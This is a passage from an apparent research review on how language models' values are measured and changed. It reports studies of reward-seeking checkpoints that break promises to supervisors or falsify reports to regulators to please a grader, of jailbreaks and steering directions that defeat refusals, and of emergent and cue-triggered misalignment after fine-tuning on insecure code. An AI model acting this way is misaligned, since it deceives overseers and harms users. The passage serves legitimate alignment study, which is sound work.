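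Their result doesn't show that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because post-training could easily have taught the model that neutrality is the acceptable answer to such a question, much as it teaches refusals. The ranking can't come only from a habit of picking one letter. Mazeika and colleagues found that models often do this when they have no clear preference, but averaging over both orders of the options turns the habit into a 50–50 split, which would give an exchange rate of one to one. GPT-4o seems to have had some leaning that decided its answer when the format didn't allow a tie.

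That leaning could be very slight, however. If the curves for two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). When b₁ − b₂ is 0.23, a slope of 0.1 gives a rate of about 10, but a slope of 1 gives a rate of only 1.26. So a rate of ten to one could come from a strong preference between countries, or from a weak one in a model that barely distinguishes saving one life from saving ten.

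Khan and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They either reversed the order of the answer options or switched between asking for the option's number and its text. These trivial changes of format often shifted a model's apparent opinion by more than the typical variation between the human answers of different countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

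They also tested preferences that the models didn't state directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and each model judged 600 pairs. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.770 on the study's measure of effect size. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed the same preference by 0.367. Preferences about hierarchy were much steadier, and none of the four changes the researchers tried had an effect above 0.106 on them. Asking for reasons changes more than the format, since a person who stops to think may also reach a different verdict.

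The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A model's preferences between very different things, such as a natural disaster and a gift, seem to stay the same when the question is reworded, while its preferences between similar things, such as two cover letters or two nationalities, often change. So a researcher who claims to have changed one of these finer preferences needs to compare that change with the change caused by a new answer format alone. Both studies used models that are now at least eighteen months old, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

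### Stated values and the advice a model gives

Stable answers about values would be little use if the model didn't act on them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether models do, using 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice and ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence and achievement. For each situation, a model first stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each value. In a separate run, it wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning. Another model then judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

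Rakshit and colleagues compared the models' stated and enacted values using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the three labels and reaches 1 when the stated and enacted values match perfectly. On a common set of 500 situations, four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 when they gave advice directly, while random labels scored about 0.30. Reasoning before giving advice lowered the score in three of the four models, for example from 0.453 to 0.415 in GPT-4o. Only Gemini-3-Flash improved, from 0.477 to 0.498. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement or power in its reasoning and then left them out of the advice. Correcting the finished advice closed the gap between stated and enacted values more reliably than correcting the reasoning.

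Some of the gap is probably due to the measurement. If the advice didn't touch on a value, the study counted it as neutral, so a model that endorsed all ten values in principle and then gave two sentences of sensible advice would score badly. The judging model also agreed with human annotators less than two humans agreed with each other (about 0.62 compared with 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). These problems affect direct and reasoned advice alike, so they don't easily explain why reasoning made the match worse. The study also tested only written advice, so it doesn't show what the same models would do with access to somebody's bank account.

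### Asking a model what it would do

Behavioural tests take a lot of resources, so it would help if a model could accurately describe how it would behave. Blandfort and Pawar cite earlier studies that disagree about whether a model's stated preferences predict its actions, and argue that the studies on both sides lack a baseline. A model's correct prediction that it would give in to a stubborn user might come from information about itself in particular, or from general information that AI assistants tend to give in.

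*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) separated these possibilities with nine evaluations of behaviour such as discrimination, reward hacking and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers questions in many academic subjects, and the researchers record how often it gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The model also predicts this rate for each subject. The correlation r between predicted and measured rates is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation.

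When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour correlated with what they did at r = 0.04, averaged over models and evaluations. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated better with their own behaviour, at 0.16. Showing the models the exact test items raised these figures to 0.24 and 0.28, which are too close to distinguish. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.35. The best predictor, at 0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which uses no self-reports.

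| What the prediction was based on | r |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, with the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

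The figure of 0.04 is low partly because some models denied a behaviour outright. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in to the user in any subject, and the study scores a constant prediction as zero. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates 0.15 lower than a generic AI agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The models failed even though they had differences to report. On tests of whether an agent follows a policy, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones, though a small improvement can't be ruled out. When a model could see the exact items, its answers about itself slightly improved predictions of its behaviour based on other models' behaviour (partial correlation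 0.12). Blandfort and Pawar caution that this could still come from a better reading of the items rather than knowledge specific to the model.

They also tried to teach four models self-knowledge by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but fine-tuning also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had acted before the training. Editing a model's values raises the same problem. If a laboratory trains a model to care about fraud victims and then asks whether it does, a "yes" may come from what the model has learned about AI assistants in general, or from the training text.

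### Contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards

Even better measurements of behaviour would not show why a model behaves as it does. Like the coin agent, a language model may have learned a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. One such goal is the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives an example in which the user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of data shows that the grader rewards even ones, and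 the model answers 4.

A single transcript like this can't show how common the tendency is, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They did this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that present the grader's preference as an established fact. The documents describe what the grader wants but never show a model acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them. The researchers didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

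Changing one belief turned out not to be enough. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code, and it starts to use them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like single quotation marks too. In early experiments, models did make inferences of this kind. So the documents set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. In one copy of the model, the grader wants feature f and the other party wants the opposite. A second copy gets the reverse. The measure is

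gap = rate of f (grader wants f) − rate of f (other party wants f).

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other party. If the model follows neither and simply tends to use single quotation marks, the two rates are equal and the gap is zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish its coding task without it. When the late checkpoint learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. With the two preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time, a gap of 78 points. For an early checkpoint the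 rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

On neutral matters of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, the model also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, so it is less likely that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to every party in the documents.

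To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the party each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. The version trained to please users was harder to identify, and on three of the four evaluations it leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to gpt-oss-120b's existing lean towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. For one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15.

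The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks are short. The fine-tuning might also change more than the intended beliefs. In the promise test, for example, both versions of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the checkpoint did before fine-tuning on the documents, perhaps because so much text about honesty made it more prominent. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't adopt the new beliefs.

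### Why different motives can pass the same tests

Suppose two models doing the overnight billing job both interrupt their work to report that customers were overcharged. One does so because it gives weight to the customers' loss, the other because it expects a grader to reward the report. If graders do reward such reports, both models get full marks on every scored version of the job. Training only uses the score, so it can't favour the first model over the second.

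More varied training fixed the coin agent's mistake, but it doesn't distinguish between the two billing models. A reward-seeker that predicts its grader well adapts to what the grader rewards, so in each new situation it gets as much reward as a model with the intended motive. If the grader makes errors, the reward-seeker could even get more.

Behavioural tests can still rule out a claimed value. If the model stops reporting that customers were overcharged once it believes the grader penalises interruptions, its earlier reports didn't show a lasting concern for them. A model that keeps reporting passes a much harder test, but it might be following a written company policy or some other authority that the experiment left out. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their list of parties is incomplete.

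A large gap also doesn't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. One model might seek it for its own sake, while another seeks it to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Both would break the promise when they believed the grader rewarded breaking it, so both would produce the same gap. Their behaviour might differ only once the grader could no longer affect what the second model cares about.

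## What can be read about values in a model's activations

The two billing models that report the overcharges for different reasons write the same message, but they may compute different things before writing it. Researchers who read activations hope to find that difference. Representations that look relevant are easy to find, for example with the probes that predicted a model's utilities. Interpreting them is harder, because a concept can be readable in a network without affecting what the network does.

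A probe can detect a representation that the model doesn't rely on, for several reasons. A text about theft contains words about theft, and the activations carry that information forward whether or not a later layer uses it. A network trained to predict text also represents information that helps it predict what characters will say. To predict a swindler's next sentence, for example, it helps to represent how much the victim stands to lose, even though the swindler gives that loss no weight. Fine-tuning can also stop a representation from affecting a decision without erasing the representation. Because a probe would succeed in all three cases, researchers can test whether the model relies on a representation only by altering it.

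### Harmfulness and refusal

A chat model receives each request inside a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the user's last word and mark the end of the turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template, in two Llama models and one Qwen model. Leaving out the closing tokens reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 98% or more to between 81% and 86% in the other two models.

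To work out what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues used the models' mistakes. Harmful requests are usually refused and harmless ones usually accepted, so ordinary cases can't separate harmfulness from refusal, just as the coin and the right-hand wall could not be separated in the training levels. The researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless ones. Then they took the exceptions, the harmful requests a model had accepted and the harmless ones it had refused, and scored each activation h by

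s = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A positive score puts the request closer to the refused harmful group.

At the last token of the request, the exceptions (harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused) mostly grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. The refused harmless requests came from a test set of prompts that tend to trigger refusals by mistake. If activations at the request's last token reflected only alarming words, these requests should have grouped with the harmful ones, but they mostly grouped with the harmless ones.

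To test causation, Zhao and colleagues took the difference in mean activations at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding either one can make a model refuse a harmless request, so counting refusals would not tell them apart. They therefore took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. A model that judges the request harmful should answer yes, while a refusal begins with no. Adding the harmfulness direction produced answers like "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No".

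This matters to anyone who wants to change a model's judgement of harm without changing its tendency to refuse. Suppose a model treats the bank's sample scam call as harmful, and its developers want it to recognise that the call has no victim. Weakening the refusal direction would make the model write the call for the bank, but also for the swindler, and the model would still classify the bank's request as harmful. A benchmark that counts refusals of the bank's request would record a success. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, reduce the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal, and that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. An auditor would therefore be wrong to conclude from a strong harmfulness signal in such a model that it would still refuse.

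The harmfulness direction also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. Editing refusal is therefore likely to affect every category at once, but correcting the model's judgement about fraud might not change its judgement about weapons.

Zhao and colleagues used the surviving harmfulness signal to build a detector that matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to recognise unsafe requests. But a model could recognise harm without giving it any weight, as a competent swindler does. The harmfulness direction looks like an input that concern for a victim would need, but a model that merely matches requests to forbidden types could use it too.

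### Values by default and values on request

A quick way to find the direction for a trait is to instruct a model to display it and compare the activations with and without the trait. This assumes that a value works in much the same way inside the network whether the model shows it unprompted or on instruction. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption for Schwartz's ten values, using two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

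The study started from 26,334 opening questions people had asked chatbots, chosen for their relevance to Schwartz's values. Each model answered twice, once with an empty system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) and once with a system prompt that assigned it a value, such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and agreed with human annotators 92.33% of the time. The difference in mean activations between the two groups gave a default vector from the first run and a prompted vector from the second.

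For each value, the default and prompted vectors pointed partly the same way at every layer. To isolate what belongs to only one of them, Han and colleagues subtracted the shared part. The fraud example shows the arithmetic. There the difference of means was d = (2, 0, 0). Suppose the same comparison, under a prompt that tells the model to care about victims, gives p = (2, 0, 2). The part of p that runs along d is

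(p · d / d · d) × d = (4 / 4) × (2, 0, 0) = (2, 0, 0),

and subtracting it from p leaves (0, 0, 2), which only the prompted expression has.

The researchers then added each vector to the activations while the model answered a standard questionnaire about Schwartz's values. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average gains across ten values and five languages were as follows.

| Vector added | Gain on multiple-choice items (6-point scale) | Gain in free answers (0 to 10) |
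|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Default, shared part removed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, shared part removed | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors steer more strongly and keep much of their effect without the shared part. The multiple-choice column supports this, but the free answers barely do, because the two kinds of vector have nearly equal effects there. The effect of the full vectors also shrinks, from at least a third of the scale's range in multiple choice to about a tenth when the model writes freely. Some of this contrast may come from tuning, because the researchers chose the layer and the steering strength on the same questionnaire. Still, both kinds of vector also shifted answers to dilemmas in which two values conflict, and ratings of replies from natural conversations.

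The two kinds of vector also led to different wording. With the default vector for achievement, the answers often used words like "work" and "project", while with the prompted vector they often used "achievement" and "goals". The model with the prompted vector thus tended to name the value it was supposed to hold. Across all ten values, answers under the default vectors had a more varied vocabulary.

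Han and colleagues subtracted the default vector from the prompted one for each of ten values and found that the remainders resembled one another (average cosine similarity 0.476), although the values are very different. They suspected that the common direction stood for following the prompt. When they tested this by adding the direction under a prompt that said the model did *not* value something, the model expressed that value less. They also added it while a system prompt cast the model as, for instance, a notorious explosives expert and the user made a harmful request. With nine attempts per case, the attacks succeeded in up to 98% of cases.

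A direction that researchers obtain by prompting a model to be kind may reflect a good deal of obedience to the prompt as well as kindness. Strengthening it could make the model kinder under a kind prompt but crueller under a cruel one. Other trait directions extracted with prompts, such as persona vectors, may have the same problem.

It is less clear that the default vectors represent the model's own values, as the paper's term "intrinsic" suggests. Almost any assistant will express achievement when someone asks for help with a promotion, so sorting answers by whether they express a value also sorts them partly by subject. The shared part of the vectors does seem to capture meaning. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and benevolence opposite achievement. The shared directions formed a similar pattern,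 but a network could learn that arrangement from text about people without favouring any of the ten. The steering results show that adding these vectors can change answers, but showing that a model's ordinary choices depend on them would require removing the direction or swapping in its coordinate from another case.

### Emotion concepts and hidden valence

Other researchers have looked for more general signals of how good or bad something is. According to *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that both predict and causally influence the model's preferences. Berg and Kaiser also describe work by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a linear representation of preference that predicts choices across tasks and personas and can control which of two options a model picks.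 Both studies go further than the work on utility probes, which predicted choices but did not test whether the model used that information to make them.

When researchers steer a model towards a positive emotion, it writes cheerful text, and any later choice may simply be a response to that text. Berg and Kaiser's own experiment separated the effect of the steering from the effect of the text by using the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens that the model uses to process later ones. If steering was on when the model processed an earlier passage, the cache keeps a trace of the steering after it stops.

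They first built a direction for valence, meaning how positive or negative a state is, from short first-person passages about states such as serenity and dread. The model then described two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, with no steering. Next the researchers ran the finished text through the model again and added the valence direction only during the passages about one zone, S. With the steering off, they asked the model to choose between S and the other zone, U. Their measure was

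m = log P(S) − log P(U),

and the effect of valence was the value of m with the steered cache minus its value with an unsteered one. Every visible word was the same in both conditions.

More positive steering made the model more likely to choose S, and random directions of the same size had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of the seven open models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. In those five, a representation that isn't visible in the text can influence a choice.

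The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit instead of the model's, and it extended to the model's predictions about a third person who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model stores the valence as a property of the zone, not as a record of how its own visit went. The model also gave up nothing by choosing, and the choice concerned places with no content, so we can infer little from it about what the model favours elsewhere.

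The more important finding for changing values is that, in OLMo-2-32B, choices came to depend on hidden valence mainly during direct preference optimisation. Berg and Kaiser repeated the test on successive versions of the model and found almost no dependence in the base model and little after supervised fine-tuning. They had steered each version strongly enough to detectably shift the tone of its writing, so the base model presumably had a working representation of valence that its choices hardly used. Preference training seems to have connected the two. The test covered only one family of models, and a base model may not treat the final question as a choice at all. Still, the result is a plausible case of training changing what a decision relies on without having to create the concept.

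In a last test, OLMo-2-32B received a tool for adjusting its own steering but was not told what the tool did. It removed negative steering more often at higher doses, and more often than it removed random directions, but it did not tend to add positive steering. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies these states.

### A value axis that measures confidence

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in Qwen3-8B for something like the critic's estimate in the coin experiment. They use "value" to mean the likelihood that the model's current approach will achieve its goal, so the title could easily mislead someone searching for moral preferences.

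Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. An axis was computed from the first paragraph after the assistant discovers the rule, as the average activation after the text meets the criterion minus the average before. The axis separated tokens before and after that point for criteria not used to construct it, with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance.

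Readings along the axis were higher when the model said it thought its answer to a math problem was correct, and they dropped when it was about to abandon an approach. They were also higher for correct code than for code with errors. Steering confirmed that the axis has a causal effect on behavior. Pushing the activations up made the model less likely to reconsider and led it to write code with fewer comments, while pushing them down had the opposite effects.

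Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word had the highest reading among the options in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The reading rose only where the assistant produced the word, not where the word appeared in the user's list. Raising the reading for an option in that list did not make the model choose it more often. The researchers interpret the axis as reflecting the model's confidence in its own course, not the desirability of the word.

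Here training changed both a preference and an internal reading, but the choice did not appear to depend on the reading. If a laboratory trained a model to protect fraud victims and then saw the reading on this axis rise during protective actions, it would have learned that the model had become more confident in those actions. Without the steering test, the laboratory might well report that the model had acquired a new value.

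### Cammarata's claim about legible neurons

Each direction in these studies spans many activation values. Most researchers had given up on reading single neurons, the units whose outputs a layer combines, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. They usually attributed this to overlap between concepts, which sparse autoencoders are meant to untangle. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish this view, argued that it was largely mistaken.

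A famous neuron in an early image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, says that it detects a V shape common to both. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron grows related offshoots during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole.)

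The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that it varies with how many weak activations the auditor includes and asks readers to treat it as a rough pointer. His earlier project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but it set a stricter standard for explanations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short descriptions captured over half the variance for just 5,203 of 307,000 neurons. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The network is the same, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% has to come from better tools, a looser standard or both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point on thezvi, where he calls the work important but denies that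 there was a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told the press that the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also finds its definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and several of its examples still look mixed to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals are understood by anyone. When they commented, a technical companion paper had not yet been published.

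In independent work, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits. Studying neurons directly may therefore be practical even if far fewer than 90% of them have a single meaning.

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on Cammarata's claim, raises the possibility that developers could change a model's values by turning down the parts responsible for cheating or deception. Nanda's other objection is that even if researchers can say what each neuron responds to, the neurons may do something different in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata himself expects "deception" to consist of many smaller parts that a single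 label would hide.

His essay also describes a pattern that people can read but the network doesn't use. In the same image model, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, and he and his colleague Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. When Cammarata checked again, he found that no later neuron uses that combination. For a neuron labeled "loss to customers" in the billing model, researchers would likewise have to find which later neurons use it, then test whether the model still interrupts the job when they switch that neuron off.

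## What happens inside a model when training data change its character

A developer has to find a representation before editing it. Training on new data doesn't require this, because the training algorithm adjusts whatever weights reduce the error on the new examples, whether or not anyone knows what those weights do. Training on new data is therefore the usual way to change a model's character and the main alternative to editing representations, but it can change far more than the developer intended.

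### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole that the assistant never mentioned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

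A replication on GPT-4o, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), found that misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, by 19.5 on the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA, and by 13.4 on its own alignment test. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that two GPT and two Qwen models scored lower on alignment after the same training. However, the replication also cites a study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B.

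In an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions like robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

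Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so emergent misalignment can't just be a loss of learned refusals. Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment when a grader rewarded wrong answers, even though a reward is only a number and gives the model much less information about how to behave than a written example does. Wang and colleagues infer that the broad change is easy to produce, perhaps because the model already represents it.

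### Persona features

To find such a representation, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from pretraining. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data and ranked the features by how much more active they became. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

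The strongest of the ten, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on pretraining text in which morally dubious characters speak. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. In both cases, the researchers used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. Across the fine-tuned models in the study, the increase in this feature's activation distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error.

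This is better evidence than a probe alone would give, because steering changed the behaviour in both directions. But it doesn't show that one feature is the whole cause. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and the features affect different behaviours. The toxic persona feature leads to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a satire feature does cause factual errors. No single feature produced the same pattern of bad behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

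The feature also became more active in some models that showed no misalignment on the behavioural test. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature's activity had already risen substantially, but the model still scored 0% on misalignment. The score rose above zero only when about 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and about 75% for code. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern after training on examples of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. It also scored 0% on the main test, but the toxic persona feature was more active, and separate tests found more deception and more willingness to remove safety checks.

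Reversing the behaviour took very little data. After about 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still slightly more common than they had been originally. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the original habit had partly survived even though the bad behaviour had mostly stopped spreading.

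### Is there one direction for misalignment?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many differently trained models made them more aligned. Directions from models trained on different bad datasets were also very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If these results held generally, developers could suppress emergent misalignment by removing one direction, whatever had caused the misalignment.

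The claim seems to hold only for datasets that resemble one another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out that the datasets behind it were all in the form of advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of −0.04. The researchers then removed directions from the model trained on bad medical advice and counted its misaligned answers.

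| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

Removing the correct direction still left more than a quarter of the misaligned answers, and removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled them. The increase is odd because removing a direction at right angles to the harmful one should not affect the harmful one. Perhaps the insecure-code direction also carried something that was suppressing misalignment in this model. Whatever the reason, a developer who used a direction from one misaligned model to repair another could make the second more misaligned.

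Li and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites. Changing only the format, by rewriting the bad advice as code or the insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

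They take this as evidence that the model does not acquire an evil persona, because a model that they only prompted to be evil showed almost no such pattern on average (−0.08). But that average combines four very different results. In Olmo the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, and in Gemma the evil prompt reversed its sign. The comparison also assumes that prompting and training produce a persona in the same way. Han and colleagues' work on Schwartz's values suggests otherwise, since prompted and default expressions of the same value used partly different directions.

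Other searches for a common mechanism have had mixed results. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the same places in differently trained models. Activations from one model could also partly replace those of another. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no internal signal that consistently appeared when the behaviour changed, and its models switched between misaligned and aligned after seemingly minor changes to the data. The models probably share some mechanisms, but the evidence for a single universal direction is poor.

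### Misalignment that returns with the right cue

The quick repair with 120 examples looks less complete given Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The researchers then added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, though the questions still had nothing to do with programming. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%.

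The cue can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, one fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when told that the user was bored on a road trip.

Training on good data after the bad data had the same weakness. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, models could pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained a code-related cue. Wang and colleagues used far fewer examples for their repair, and their main test questions contained no such cue. Their result shows that misaligned behaviour had become rare on ordinary questions, but not whether it would have returned on prompts that resembled the training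 data.

This is also a problem for instilling good values. A model trained to protect fraud victims could learn to do so only in text that looks like the training examples.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, suggests why training a model to write insecure code can also lead it to praise Nazis. On this theory, a pretrained network can simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips security holes into a client's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code would make the Assistant more malicious in other ways too.

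In its strictest form, the idea treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule. For a request x and a response y,

P(character given x and y) is proportional to P(y given x and character) × P(character).

Suppose the network starts with a probability of 0.99 that the Assistant is a careful programmer and 0.01 that it is a saboteur. The careful programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of answers and the saboteur in 50%. After one insecure answer, the probability of the saboteur is

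0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34.

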